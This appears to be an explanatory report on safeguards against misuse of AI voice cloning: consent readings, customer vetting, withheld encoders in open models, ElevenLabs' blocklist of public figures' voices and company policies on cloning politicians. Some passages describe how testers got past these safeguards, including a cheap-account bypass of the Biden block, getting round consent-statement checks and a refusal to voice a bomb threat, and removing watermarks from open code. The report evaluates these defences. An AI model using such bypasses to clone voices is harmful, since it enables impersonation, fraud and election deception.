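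Speechify announced the new method on 13 August, 17 days after the Consumer Federation of America's complaint. Releasebot's *Speechify Updates & Release Notes* (2026), an outside copy of the company's announcements, shows that Speechify first told some customers the old method would stop on 1 September, then gave 7 October as "the date that holds". It switched the old method off on 23 September for every customer, including those whose software still used an older version of the interface. Speechify normally gives 12 months' notice of such changes, but it decided that cloning a voice without checking the speaker's agreement was a safety liability.

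Cloning a voice with Speechify now takes two requests. The developer's program first sends the speaker's full name and receives a phrase, which the speaker reads aloud. The program then sends the voice sample and a recording of the reading. The reading must last 5 to 30 seconds, according to Speechify's *Voice Cloning Quickstart*. Speechify transcribes it, compares the text with the phrase, and checks that the same person speaks in both recordings. It returns different errors for a misread phrase, a different speaker, and a recording that is silent or too short to judge.

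Each phrase works once, only for the customer who asked for it, and only for a short time. According to the current version of Speechify's *Voice Cloning API*, a refused attempt also uses up the phrase, so the next attempt starts with a new one. This prevents someone from editing a fake reading repeatedly until it passes, while an honest speaker who stumbles over a word needs only a few more seconds.

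Developers send a file of the speaker reading the consent phrase. In Speechify's own console, the speaker must read the phrase into a microphone, even if the customer uploaded the voice sample as a file, according to Speechify's general guide to cloning.

The change has two gaps. First, voices that customers cloned under the old method still work, including any made in the six weeks between the announcement and the switch-off. Speechify could have asked for a reading for those voices too, although that would have broken products whose speakers were no longer available. Second, the new rules apply to the developer service and its console, but the announcement doesn't mention Speechify's reading app or its Studio product, which the complaint was mostly about.

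### Hugging Face's consent gate

*Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, tries to prove with a single recording that the speaker is present and agrees. Hugging Face published the design as a demonstration with code that anyone can copy. It calls the design a "voice consent gate" because the cloning model cannot run until the speaker has said the right words.

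A language model writes two new sentences for each request. In one, the speaker agrees to let a named model generate audio in their voice. The other is an everyday remark, for example about the smell of a nearby coffee shop, meant to cover a good range of vowels and consonants. The speaker reads both aloud, and speech recognition software checks the recording against the text. Hugging Face recommends recording directly from the microphone and not allowing uploads, so that nobody can submit a doctored older recording.

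The demonstration then clones the voice from that same recording, so there is no second recording to compare and no need for speaker matching. Current models need only a few seconds of speech, so the consent statement can also be the sample. Without a matching threshold, there is no risk of rejecting a genuine speaker who sounds different that day.

The saving applies only to instant clones. A professional clone needs more speech, from about a minute for Alania-2 to at least 30 minutes for ElevenLabs. Few people would read consent statements for half an hour, so a provider would have to add other recordings and match them to the speaker. Hugging Face suggests a variant of the gate for uploaded files but leaves speaker matching to later versions. It also concedes that someone could generate the consent sentence with a different text-to-speech system. Because the code is public and runs on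 the user's own machine, a user can also delete the gate. The design is more useful for a company that runs the model on its own servers, where customers cannot change the code.

### The procedures compared

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, found in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the six companies it examined failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The two exceptions were Descript, which makes audio and video editing software, and Resemble AI. It is less clear exactly what those two require of a speaker, so the table leaves their details open.

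| Provider | Phrase | Recording | Speaker matching | Named in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Fixed, with names filled in | Uploaded, or live in the portal | Yes | The speaker and the customer's company |
| OpenAI | Fixed | Uploaded | Yes | OpenAI |
| Google | Fixed | Uploaded | None described | Google |
| xAI, console | Passphrase, possibly fixed | Live | Yes | Nobody, in the published example |
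| xAI, enterprise API | None described | Uploaded sample only | None described | No statement |
| Speechify | New each time | Live in the console, uploaded by developers | Yes | Unclear |
| ElevenLabs, professional | New each time | Live on the website, uploaded by developers | Yes | Unclear |
| Hugging Face | New each time | Live | Not needed | The cloning model |
| Descript | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
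| Resemble AI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

None of the large companies appears to publish its threshold or its error rates. Two providers with "Yes" under speaker matching could therefore be running very different checks, and customers can only find out by trying them. One might reject a third of genuine speakers, while another might accept anyone of the right sex and accent.

In theory, the best consent phrase would change each time, mention cloning, and name both the speaker and the company that will control the clone. No provider in the table clearly does all of this. Microsoft's phrase includes both names but doesn't change each time. Hugging Face's phrase changes each time and mentions cloning, but doesn't name the company. Speechify asks the developer for the speaker's name before it issues the phrase, so it could easily include the name, and may already do so.

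### What the speaker has agreed to

None of the published statements specifies how the clone will be used. An actress who reads OpenAI's sentence for an airline's phone menu has agreed to "a synthetic voice model" with no limit on its use. If the airline later puts her clone in a political advertisement, the recording will support the airline's claim that she consented, and only her contract, if she has one, can protect her.

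Microsoft comes closest to addressing how a cloned voice will be used. For its professional voices, it requires customers to describe the intended use, and the description must match what they wrote when applying for access. But customers make that commitment to Microsoft, and the sentence the speaker reads to give consent does not include it. A provider could fairly easily add a few words to that sentence, such as "for telephone menus", but it would then need to scan the text the clone reads to check that the customer keeps to that use.

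The consent recording is still useful in a later dispute. Speechify describes the reading as the voice's consent record and appears to keep it as evidence for as long as the voice exists. If a woman complains that somebody cloned her voice without permission, the company can listen to the recording it accepted. She might recognise the recording or realise that it is a fake.

Keeping recordings puts the speaker's privacy at risk, and speaker matching adds to that risk because an embedding that identifies a person by voice is biometric data. PatientDesk AI asks the speaker for separate consent to the matching, never stores the embeddings, and deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training. Keeping less data better protects her privacy but may leave less evidence if she complains a year later.

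The law already affects where companies offer these checks. xAI sells custom voices only in the United States, and not in Illinois. It gives no reason, but Illinois has a strict biometric privacy law that covers voiceprints and lets people sue. Speechify refuses cloning requests from some places, which it does not list, citing its legal obligations. It judges location by the IP address of the computer that sends the request, so if a developer's server sends it, the server's location counts, not that of the person reading the phrase.

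## Restricting who gets a cloning model

A consent recording shows little about the customer, who might run a hospital or a fake investment scheme. Some providers therefore vet customers before letting them clone any voice, and then ask for the speaker's consent. OpenAI went further and withheld a working cloning model from nearly everyone for years.

### OpenAI and Voice Engine

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022, shortly before ElevenLabs let free accounts clone celebrities' voices. OpenAI tested the model internally on a mix of public and private voices, and from the summer of 2023 it demonstrated the results to senior policymakers.

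The first two products built on Voice Engine didn't let customers clone anyone. In September 2023 the model began to power ChatGPT's voice mode, using the voices of actors whom OpenAI had chosen with the help of talent agencies and casting directors. In November developers got six preset voices, each based on 15 seconds of a professional actor's speech.

OpenAI began testing its voice cloning model with a small group of partners in late 2023 and made the test public in March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*. The education company Age of Learning used the model for lessons, and HeyGen used it to translate videos while keeping the original speaker's voice. Dimagi, which makes tools for community health workers, used it to give those workers feedback in languages such as Swahili. A hospital group used it to restore a patient's voice.

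Partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. They also could not offer a tool that let individual users create their own voices, so every new voice came through an organisation that OpenAI had picked. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

OpenAI said it was not releasing the model widely because of the risk of impersonation, which it considered especially prominent in an election year. The Biden robocall had gone out two months earlier. OpenAI also wanted other institutions to prepare, for example by having banks stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. It argued that any broad release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly taking part and a list of prominent people whose voices the service would refuse to copy.

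In June 2024 Voice Engine was still not widely available. OpenAI also restricted GPT-4o, a newer model that could produce speech directly, to preset voices.

OpenAI still restricts cloning in late 2026. Customers who want to clone a voice from a recording must contact the sales team, and OpenAI does not explain in its developer guide what makes a customer eligible. An approved organisation can make up to 20 such voices, each with a consent recording. Requiring these recordings meets the first of the two conditions OpenAI set in 2024, at least for these customers. OpenAI does not mention the second condition, a list of voices to refuse, in the guide.

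### Voices made from a description

All of OpenAI's API customers, who use its models through their own software, can create a voice from a written description, such as a warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch and an unhurried delivery. The guide suggests wording for qualities such as accent, apparent age, texture and pace. Creating a voice is free, and an organisation can keep up to 100, but the voices work only with GPT-Live.

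These voices avoid the consent question because the customer does not supply anyone's speech. The model learned to speak from recordings of real people, but the customer isn't asking it to copy any one of them. Such a description also fits thousands of people, so it would be of little use to a scammer trying to impersonate a victim's daughter. In tests by Barrington and colleagues, listeners rarely mistook two similar-sounding speakers for the same person.

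The argument is weaker for famous people. OpenAI tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character, and software can easily look for names. But an advertiser could instead ask for an elderly American man with a deep, slow, resonant voice, suited to narrating films about penguins. Many listeners would think of the same actor, and the advertiser could profit from that without typing his name or uploading a recording of him. The question of consent then returns, because the advertiser is trading on a real person's identity.

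A more patient customer could generate dozens of voices from ordinary descriptions and keep the one that sounds most like the target. Neither the descriptions nor the final choice would look suspicious. OpenAI's limit of 100 voices makes this harder, unless customers can delete voices and generate more. A voice can also resemble someone by accident, and OpenAI warns that different customers may end up with similar voices. A provider could detect resemblances to well-known people by comparing finished voices with recordings of them, but it has no such recordings of private individuals.

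Described voices also don't prevent scams that work in any voice, such as the parcel-fee scam. Opening some voices to everyone and reserving others for approved customers therefore protects the people whose voices might be copied more than the people who receive scam calls.

### How Microsoft, Google and xAI choose customers

Microsoft has the most explicit procedure. Under its mid-2025 access rules, only "managed" customers, meaning those who already worked with a Microsoft account team, could use its professional voice cloning. Applicants filled in a form and chose their intended use from a list. Microsoft rejected applications from personal email addresses and usually replied within 5 to 10 business days. Approved customers could use the service only for the purpose they had registered, and Microsoft could later ask them to verify their details again.

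According to the rules, Microsoft was not accepting requests to become a managed customer. Those without that status could still fill in the form, and Microsoft would contact them if a place in an eligibility programme opened.

Microsoft continued to restrict access when it released a newer model that can copy a voice from a clip of a few seconds. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026), customers who want to clone a voice must apply through the same kind of review and then upload the speaker's consent statement.

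In spring 2025 Google Cloud announced that its instant cloning product was generally available to customers on an allowlist, a list of those it had approved. It promised "rigorous diligence" to verify that customers had permission to use the voices.

It is less clear whether the allowlist still applies. In December 2025 Google Cloud still marked the product as a private preview in every region. By January 2026 the Chinese edition of its documentation, *Chirp 3:即時 Custom Voice*, no longer carried that label or mentioned any restriction. Google may have opened the product to everyone, or it may only have rearranged the page.

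The answer matters because Google's other controls look thin. Google documents no speaker matching and sets no limit on the total number of voices a customer can clone. It turns each voice into a long string of text, called a voice cloning key, which the customer stores and sends back with each request. A project can create 10 keys a minute, or 14,400 a day. By comparison, OpenAI allows 20 cloned voices per organisation.

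xAI restricts one route to cloning and leaves another open. Customers can make up to 30 voices free of charge in its console, where the speaker reads a phrase live. On the enterprise route, which has no documented consent check, xAI rejects requests from customers without a contract. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, require both approval and a consent recording.

### What vetting catches and who it leaves out

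Vetting can catch the advertiser with the invented patient, even though no consent check would stop him. A reviewer can ask who the patient is if he has to describe the project. If he lies on the form, Microsoft can withdraw his access for using the voice outside its registered purpose, without proving that anyone was defrauded.

Restricting access also makes a stolen or fake consent recording less useful. A leaked file of an actress reading OpenAI's consent sentence, or a convincing synthetic version, is useless to someone who can't get an account with cloning switched on. Steven Kramer's robocall shows how much the lack of vetting can matter, since the magician who made the audio needed only a cheap ElevenLabs subscription. Microsoft would have rejected the magician if he had applied from a personal email address, and if he had applied through a company, he would have had to invent an acceptable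 use for a clone of the president's voice.

However, a review can be no more reliable than the information on the form. A fraudster can register a company, and an employee of an honest customer can misuse its account. Vetting a customer also reveals little about that customer's own customers. HeyGen, for example, makes avatars for other businesses, so OpenAI had to rely on HeyGen to know who those businesses were. None of these providers appears to publish how many applicants it rejects or how many approved customers it later cuts off, so outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are.

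These restrictions mostly exclude individuals and small developers. An author who wants to narrate her own book has a strong claim to her voice, but Microsoft's rules would have excluded her because she had no account team, and OpenAI's 2024 rules barred its partners from building a tool for her. A two-person company making reading software for children would also have struggled to get access, while a large advertising agency might have gained it easily. People losing their speech would have needed an institution to act for them.

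xAI's console would let the author clone her voice in a few minutes, because she can prove who she is by reading aloud. This is a good reason to combine the two approaches. A provider could let anyone clone their own voice after a live reading and keep vetting for customers who want to clone other people, or to create voices in bulk.

Safety may not be the only reason for these restrictions. Companies often sell new products to large customers first, because those customers pay more and need less support per dollar spent. xAI, for instance, does not explain why it reserves its API for enterprise customers. A restriction that also helps sales can still prevent abuse, but it is weaker evidence that the company thinks the risk requires it.

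### What anyone can download

Vetting works only if the customer needs the provider, and several good open-weight models can clone voices.

One example is Chatterbox, an open model from Resemble AI. Its licence lets people use, change and redistribute it almost freely. Resemble AI was one of the two companies that Consumer Reports excepted from its criticism of cloning services, but anyone who downloads Chatterbox can clone a voice without the company knowing. In a July 2025 comparison by Kyutai, a French research lab, software scored Chatterbox's English clones at 70.3 for similarity to the original speaker. ElevenLabs' two models scored 48.3 and 57.4, though the better one made fewer mistakes with the words. Kyutai was promoting its own model and used only 15 English news articles, but Chatterbox was clearly not far behind on likeness.

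Others can extend such a model. *BanglaBox* (Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) adapted Chatterbox to the Bangla spoken in Bangladesh, using 520 hours of speech from 36 speakers. The adapted model clones a new voice from 5 to 10 seconds of audio. On a scale where real recordings of the same speaker scored 0.85, its clones scored 0.58 from 5 seconds and 0.627 from 10. The team released the model without conditions. More than 230 million people speak Bangla, and the team knew of no other open model that could clone voices in the Bangladeshi variety, so the release has obvious legitimate value.

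BanglaBox inherits a watermark from Chatterbox, and the software adds it to every clip. The watermark may help investigators when the person who made the clip didn't know or care about it. But the code is public, so users can delete the step that adds it.

The team also describes its speakers' consent as a safeguard. That consent covers research but not commercial use, yet the team released the recordings under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use. Even researchers who collect careful consent can lose the ability to enforce its limits once they publish the data.

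### Releasing a model without the cloning part

Some makers publish a model's weights but withhold the part that copies new voices. In many cloning models, an encoder turns a reference recording into a set of numbers describing the voice, and the rest of the model uses those numbers to turn text into speech. A maker can keep the encoder private and publish the rest, along with the numbers for a few approved voices. Users can then generate as much speech as they like, but only in those voices.

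When Kyutai released a model in July 2025, it withheld voice cloning "to prevent abuse" (Kyutai, 2025) and offered hundreds of voices from existing speech collections instead. It also invited people to donate their voices anonymously. This raises a small consent problem, because it is hard to be sure that an anonymous donor is the person in the recording.

Six months later, Kyutai took a different approach with a smaller model, Pocket TTS. According to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*, users who run it on their own machines can clone the voice in any audio sample. Harvey's *Meet Pocket TTS* (2026) reported that it needs 5 seconds of speech and runs on an ordinary laptop processor. Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* states that users must share their contact details and accept conditions prohibiting cloning without "explicit and lawful consent" before they can download the model. This again relies on attestation,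 but Kyutai can't see what users generate afterwards.

The conditions are also easy to avoid. Hugging Face's *PocketTTS ONNX* offers a converted copy with Kyutai's rules attached, and users agree to them by downloading or using the files. Kyutai also released a version without cloning, which a community project, Hugging Face's *phoonnx pocket tts*, uses as the source of its speaker files.

The French company Mistral AI still withholds the encoder. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, 2026) reports that Mistral's model can clone a voice from 3 seconds of audio and that native speakers preferred its clones to those of ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons. Flash v2.5 was the weaker of the two ElevenLabs models in Kyutai's test, so the result doesn't show that Mistral's model beats ElevenLabs' best.

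The result also does not describe the free download. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model, explains that the public files lack the encoder and that supplying a reference recording causes an error. Users of the download get 20 preset voices. To clone a voice, they must use Mistral's own online service, which Mistral AI advertises as needing the same 3 seconds of audio.

Mistral also has a commercial reason to leave cloning out of the free model. According to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*, the free version is for non-commercial use only, and businesses pay for access through the API. Plenty of people still seem to want the model without cloning. Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* showed 86,736 downloads in one month, though some of those will be automated or repeated.

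Withholding the encoder is probably the strongest of these measures. A skilled engineer could in principle train a replacement on speech generated by the published part of the model, which can produce an unlimited amount, but that takes much more work than deleting a watermark or ticking a box.

### Microsoft's withdrawn model

Microsoft found that a released model is hard to withdraw. On 25 August 2025 it released VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the code, after finding that people had used the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) does not describe those uses or report how many Microsoft found.

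Versions of the model remained available despite reports that Microsoft had deleted it. In May 2026 the project's page still linked to the weights of the smaller version, although the code for running it was gone. In August 2026 a developer's copy of the larger version was still available, with installation instructions, on the Hugging Face page *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*.

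Microsoft was more careful with the next speech model in the series, released in December 2025. It supplied voices only in encoded form and asked anyone who wanted a different voice to contact the team. Microsoft (2025) said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to make the speech start faster.

The table lists what each download allows.

| Model | Released | Can a user clone a new voice? | Maker's restriction |
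|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterbox | By 2025 | Yes | Watermark, which users can remove |
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B | July 2025 | No | Encoder withheld |
| VibeVoice-TTS | August 2025 | Yes, according to users | Code withdrawn, but copies remain |
| VibeVoice-Realtime | December 2025 | No | Voices supplied already encoded |
| Pocket TTS | January 2026 | Yes | Contact details and terms of use |
| Voxtral TTS | March 2026 | No | Encoder withheld |
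| BanglaBox | October 2026 | Yes | Inherited watermark, which users can remove |

### Do gates only move abuse elsewhere?

The main objection to restricting access is that it inconveniences honest people while criminals just use a different tool. After Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News argued that the "cat is out of the bag" and people will have to live with the technology. If a fraudster can clone a voice on a laptop from 5 seconds of audio, a refusal from OpenAI's sales team would do little to protect his victims. Meanwhile, an author with no account team still can't use OpenAI's model. Restrictions might even make matters worse by pushing the fraudster away from services that could trace and ban him.

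The usual reply is that most abusers use whatever tool is easiest, and many will give up if it is closed to them. The best evidence is that the people behind the 4chan clips of 2023 and the Biden robocall of 2024 used ElevenLabs. The forum thread on VibeVoice concerned a post from 2021, which suggests that cloning technology was in circulation before both incidents, but these abusers apparently preferred a website that did the work for them.

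This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the free tools of 2021 may have sounded much worse than ElevenLabs did in 2023, so abusers may have chosen ElevenLabs for quality as much as convenience. That difference has since shrunk, and so has the effort required. Kyutai says a single command is enough to run Pocket TTS. Second, cases involving commercial services are easier to discover. ElevenLabs could trace the robocall to an account, but there is no account to trace when someone clones a voice at home. Open-weight models could therefore be behind many scam calls without anyone knowing.

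Microsoft found misuse of a freely available model within 11 days, which is some evidence on the other side. This shows that some people misuse open models, but not that restrictions on other services led them there. Some of them might never have paid for a commercial service.

The displacement argument is stronger against vetting than against a live consent reading. Determined fraudsters can avoid either by downloading a model, so both do about equally little to stop them. But a reading takes an honest speaker less than a minute, while vetting can keep a small developer from offering a product at all. If a reading would also deter easily discouraged abusers, the extra benefit of vetting comes mainly from catching the complicit speakers and fake consent recordings that a reading misses. Those may be common enough to justify vetting for bulk access, but they are a weak reason to turn away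 people who want to clone their own voices.

Researchers could test the displacement argument by repeating Pindrop's analysis of the Biden call on a large collection of scam recordings. The recordings would need to come from before and after a provider tightened its rules, as Speechify did in September 2026. If the number of scam calls made with Speechify's voices fell and the number made with open-weight models rose by as much, the tighter rules would only have moved the abuse. If the total fell, some scammers would have given up. No such comparison appears to have been published, and it would require recordings that most victims never make.

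## Blocking the voices of public figures

A provider can keep a blocklist of voices it refuses to clone. It compares each new sample with those voices and rejects any match, whatever the customer claims. This check requires no application form from the customer and no reading from the speaker. ElevenLabs calls its list "no-go voices" and created it after the fake Biden robocall of January 2024.

### From the robocall to the no-go list

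The call told Democrats to save their votes for the November election. According to GZERO Media, the man behind it was an ally of Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination.

After the security company Pindrop identified ElevenLabs as the almost certain source of the audio, ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. Murphy and colleagues report that Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, reached a conclusion similar to Pindrop's after running a copy of the audio through ElevenLabs' classifier.

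Cloning Biden's voice did not in itself break ElevenLabs' rules at the time. Its website allowed clones of politicians if the clips were humorous or mocking and listeners could tell that they were parody. ElevenLabs would therefore not have wanted to stop a customer who uploaded a Biden speech until the clone told people not to vote.

In February ElevenLabs began to block some voices outright, announcing that it would detect and prevent clones of candidates in presidential or prime-ministerial elections, starting with the United States and the United Kingdom. The list of blocked voices then grew. Shortly before the American election of November 2024, ElevenLabs said it included "hundreds" of people, among them celebrities. *What are No-Go Voices?*, ElevenLabs' help page for customers, used to describe the list as covering political figures and now describes it as covering "prominent public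 figures". In 2026 ElevenLabs said that it adds to the list in response to the news, user reports and its own monitoring, and as new election campaigns begin.

### How a blocklist works

ElevenLabs calls its method proprietary and has not explained it, but blocking a list of voices requires the same basic steps for any provider. The provider collects recordings of each person it wants to protect and turns them into speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers used to match voices. When a customer uploads a sample, the software compares its embedding with every stored one. If any similarity reaches a threshold, the provider refuses to clone the voice.

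Mistaking two people for one has a different cost here. In a consent check it lets an impostor in, but on a blocklist it turns away an honest customer. A blocklist also has many more chances to make this mistake, because it compares each sample with hundreds of voices instead of one. Suppose p is the chance that an ordinary customer's voice falsely matches any one entry, and the list has N entries. If the comparisons are independent, then:

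chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The Turkish check that Saygili and colleagues tested wrongly matched 0.45% of pairs of different speakers. If comparisons were independent, a list of 500 voices would block 1 − 0.9955^500, or about 90%, of honest customers at that rate. To block only 1% of them, the rate would have to fall to about 0.002%, or one false match in 50,000 comparisons. The real numbers would be less extreme because comparisons are not independent. For example, a young woman's voice will rarely match any of the elderly men on the list. But a longer list still needs a stricter threshold, which misses more clones of the people on it. A sample from a noisy rally, for example, might score too low against a studio interview. Storing several recordings of each person would help.

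Customers who are wrongly blocked will mostly be people who sound like someone famous, such as a politician's brother. The natural remedy is a live reading, which would show that the voice in the sample is the customer's own. But a fraudster with a ready-made clone of the politician might pass the same check, so a cautious provider would also ask for an identity document. An impressionist is a harder case, because listeners will think they are hearing the president he imitates, even though the voice is his own and he agrees to the cloning.

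### Who is on the list

Providers also have to decide whose voices to protect, and they usually think of people who are famous in their own markets. *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, lists fakes from earlier elections. A clip from February 2023 cloned the voices of a Nigerian party leader and his running mate, and one from September 2023 cloned those of a Slovak party leader and a journalist. A list that started with US and UK candidates would not have included any of the four.

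Local figures are even harder to protect. The United States has about half a million elected officials, most of them in towns, counties and school districts. A clone of a county clerk's voice announcing that a polling place has moved could fool people who know her voice, but nobody at a voice company would have heard of her. The provider could add every official to its blocklist, but it would need recordings of each, and there would be many more false matches.

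The list also doesn't protect most fraud victims, because the voices used to deceive them belong to private people. Senator Hassan's letters, published by the Joint Economic Committee, describe a bank manager in Hong Kong who authorised $35 million in transfers in 2020 after hearing a clone of a client's voice. In 2019, the manager of a British energy company wired more than $240,000 on orders given in a clone of his boss's voice. The client, the boss, and a teenager whose voice a scammer uses to phone a grandmother would not be obvious choices for a list of prominent public figures.

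Providers could extend the protection by letting anyone register their own voice for blocking, though none of the large companies appears to offer this. A provider would have to check that each voice belongs to the person registering it, since otherwise a competitor could register a narrator's voice to stop her from cloning it. It would also have to store biometric data on people who have never been its customers, and those people would have to register separately with every provider.

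### Testing the blocks

Soon after ElevenLabs announced the safeguard, journalists found a way around it. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reports that anyone could open an account for an introductory price of $1 a month, upload about a minute of audio, and get a clone of Biden's voice that would read any text. The site also cloned Taylor Swift's voice, but this is weaker evidence that the software failed, because the announced list covered only election candidates and she may not have been on it.

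In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran a larger test on the six most visited voice cloning tools open to the public. Its researchers tried to clone the voices of eight politicians with each tool. Three were American (Biden, Trump and Kamala Harris), two were British (Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer) and three held office in France or the EU (Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton). For each politician they used about two minutes of speech from one public video. They then tried to make each clone read five false statements, including a warning not to vote because of bomb threats and an admission of misusing campaign funds, for a total of 40 tests per tool and 240 overall. They counted a test as a safety failure if at least two researchers agreed that the clip could mislead people.

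| Tool | Convincing clip | Blocked | Unconvincing clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| All six | 193 | 25 | 22 |

The headline failure rate was 80%. The researchers judged the clips themselves, knowing they were fake, so an independent panel might have reached a different figure. But the main finding does not depend on their judgment, because five of the six tools ultimately blocked no recordings.

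ElevenLabs blocked 25 recordings, five statements in each of the five American and British voices. Global News reports that it did so immediately. The tool allowed the voices of the three European politicians, and 14 of their 15 clips were convincing. None of the three was a candidate in an American or British election, so the test mostly shows whom ElevenLabs had put on its list. The matching worked every time for the people on the list, but the test covered only five of their voices, with one sample of each. Together with 404 Media's result, this suggests that the block stopped someone who simply uploaded a speech, but not someone willing to spend time getting around it.

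The other tools' safeguards were less effective. Descript, Invideo AI and Veed required a recording of a specific statement before they would clone a voice, which should have protected politicians along with everyone else. The researchers got past this requirement, and 99 of the 120 tests with these three tools produced a convincing clip. Invideo AI at first refused to voice the bomb threat for two of the politicians, but the researchers obtained those clips too.

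Nobody appears to have repeated the whole test since. The closest to a repeat is the Consumer Federation of America's 2026 test of Speechify, which had failed all 40 of its tests in 2024 and still produced a clone of Biden. ElevenLabs has expanded its list so much that the result for Macron is probably out of date, but no public test confirms this.

ElevenLabs should know how well the block works. In her letter, Hassan asked the company how many attempts to clone a no-go voice it had detected, how many it had stopped while the user was still trying, and how many had succeeded. She also asked for its estimate of the success rate. These numbers don't seem to be public. An outside test on a few hundred listed and unlisted voices would be more informative, because it would also count the clones that ElevenLabs misses.

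### What the companies forbid

Providers also have written rules, which differ mainly in whether the politician's consent matters. Microsoft's is the strictest. *Digital speech gets neural overhaul* (Wright, 2021) reported that when Microsoft opened its voice cloning service to approved customers in February 2021, its code of conduct barred them from simulating politicians or government officials "even with their consent". Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* later extended the rule to images. In February 2025 Microsoft merged several codes into one for all its enterprise AI services, and the April version still contained the ban. Simulating other people's voices requires "explicit and valid consent". Microsoft does not appear to run a blocklist, so it presumably relies on its review of applicants to enforce the rule.

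LANDR, which makes tools for musicians, has a similar ban. Its *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services* forbids impersonating candidates or elected officials "regardless of whether authorization was obtained".

ElevenLabs has changed its position on satire. In January 2024 it allowed obvious parody, and that April it banned impersonating candidates and elected officials, but only "for non-satirical purposes". By the autumn, it summarised the rule as a ban on mimicking their voices, without mentioning satire. Under the October 2026 version of its policy, ElevenLabs considers context, including the content's purpose, when it reviews possible violations, which may leave some room for satire. It also requires public authorities to get written approval before using its services.

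OpenAI's guide to custom voices has no comparable ban. It bars requests for named people only when a voice is made from a description, and a politician who wanted a clone from a recording would have to read the same consent sentence as anyone else. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* instead limits use, prohibiting mass-produced messages for or against a candidate, including audio, but allowing accessibility support.

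### Should consent make a difference?

The best reason for a flat ban is that politicians' consent is unusually hard to check, and a provider that never accepts consent can't be tricked by a forgery of it. A forger can use the hours of politicians' speech online to fake a consent recording, and an aide may claim authority he doesn't have. The 99 convincing clips from tools that required a spoken statement are further evidence that consent is hard to check.

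A flat ban could also help listeners. If no official ever used a clone, anyone who found that a recording of a senator was synthetic would know that it didn't come from the senator. Once offices use clones for ordinary announcements, someone has to ask the office whether a synthetic recording is real. But one company's ban can't give listeners that certainty while its competitors allow official clones, and some politicians already use them. Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, addressed voters from prison in an AI version of his voice, according to GZERO Media.

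Khan's case also illustrates the argument for exceptions. He had a message for voters and no way to record it. A mayor might want to issue a flood warning in five languages she doesn't speak. In both cases the politician wants the message to go out, but a rule meant to prevent others from faking politicians' speech would block it. The provider could separately address honesty toward listeners by requiring an announcement that the voice is AI-generated.

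Consent is a more useful test for celebrities, because licensing a voice is already part of their business. Techyes' *Elevenlabs iconic voice marketplace ai audio* describes a marketplace where ElevenLabs offers famous voices with the permission of "verified" performers and rights owners. Michael Caine is one of the few living people on it. It also offers the voices of Mark Twain and Alan Turing, whose real voices hardly any listener would recognise. A blocklist works well alongside this marketplace, because the provider can refuse every upload of Caine's voice and still sell the licensed version.

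Satire needs a justification other than consent, because its targets will rarely agree to it. A comedian who clones a president's voice to mock him is doing something that democracies normally protect, and the audience may understand the joke. But people share clips without their context, as the dispute over the fake Kamala Harris advertisement showed. Software that screens the uploaded sample can't make an exception for satire, because it runs before there is a script. A provider could approve particular programmes by hand. Otherwise comedians would have to go back to impressions, which is a loss, but a smaller one than losing the right to mock.

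### Jennifer Wexton's clone

Jennifer Wexton, a Democrat who represented a Virginia district in Congress, learned in 2023 that she had progressive supranuclear palsy, a brain disease that impaired her speech. She used an ordinary text-to-speech app, which sounded robotic. ElevenLabs saw her using it and contacted her office, according to ABC News' *A neurological disorder stole her voice*. Her staff sent the company more than an hour of her old speeches and public appearances, WFDD reports. In July 2024 she used the clone to give a speech on the House floor, probably the first there in a cloned voice.

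Wexton types what she wants to say, moves the text around with a stylus and presses play. The clone was trained on speeches, so it makes everything sound like "some big proclamation", which her sons dislike. She doesn't use it to ask her husband for the ketchup. But she cried when she first heard it, and told the interviewer that it "reminds listeners that I am still me".

Microsoft's rule would have forbidden all this, since she was a government official and her consent would not have counted. Whether LANDR's wording would have forbidden it depends on whether a person's use of her own cloned voice can count as impersonation. Taken literally, ElevenLabs' ban on mimicking elected officials would also have covered her. But the company's post setting out that ban began by celebrating its work for lawmakers who had regained their voices. ElevenLabs evidently makes an exception for a lawmaker's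 own use, although the post doesn't state one.

The arguments for a flat ban are weak in her case. ElevenLabs dealt directly with her office, so forged consent was unlikely, and she had announced the clone publicly, so her colleagues knew what they were hearing. Under a ban, she could still have taken part in debates with the synthetic voice she already had, but Jori Fleisher, a doctor who treats the disease, argues that robotic voices add to the stigma patients face and lead them to withdraw from other people.

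Someone else might still get hold of the finished clone. Wexton's team allowed only three people to use it and tightened the program's security. Wexton thinks the technology needs more guardrails. Hany Farid, who worked on the listening tests with Barrington, was moved by Wexton's speech and supports this use, but he wants cloning companies to identify their customers and keep all the audio they generate.

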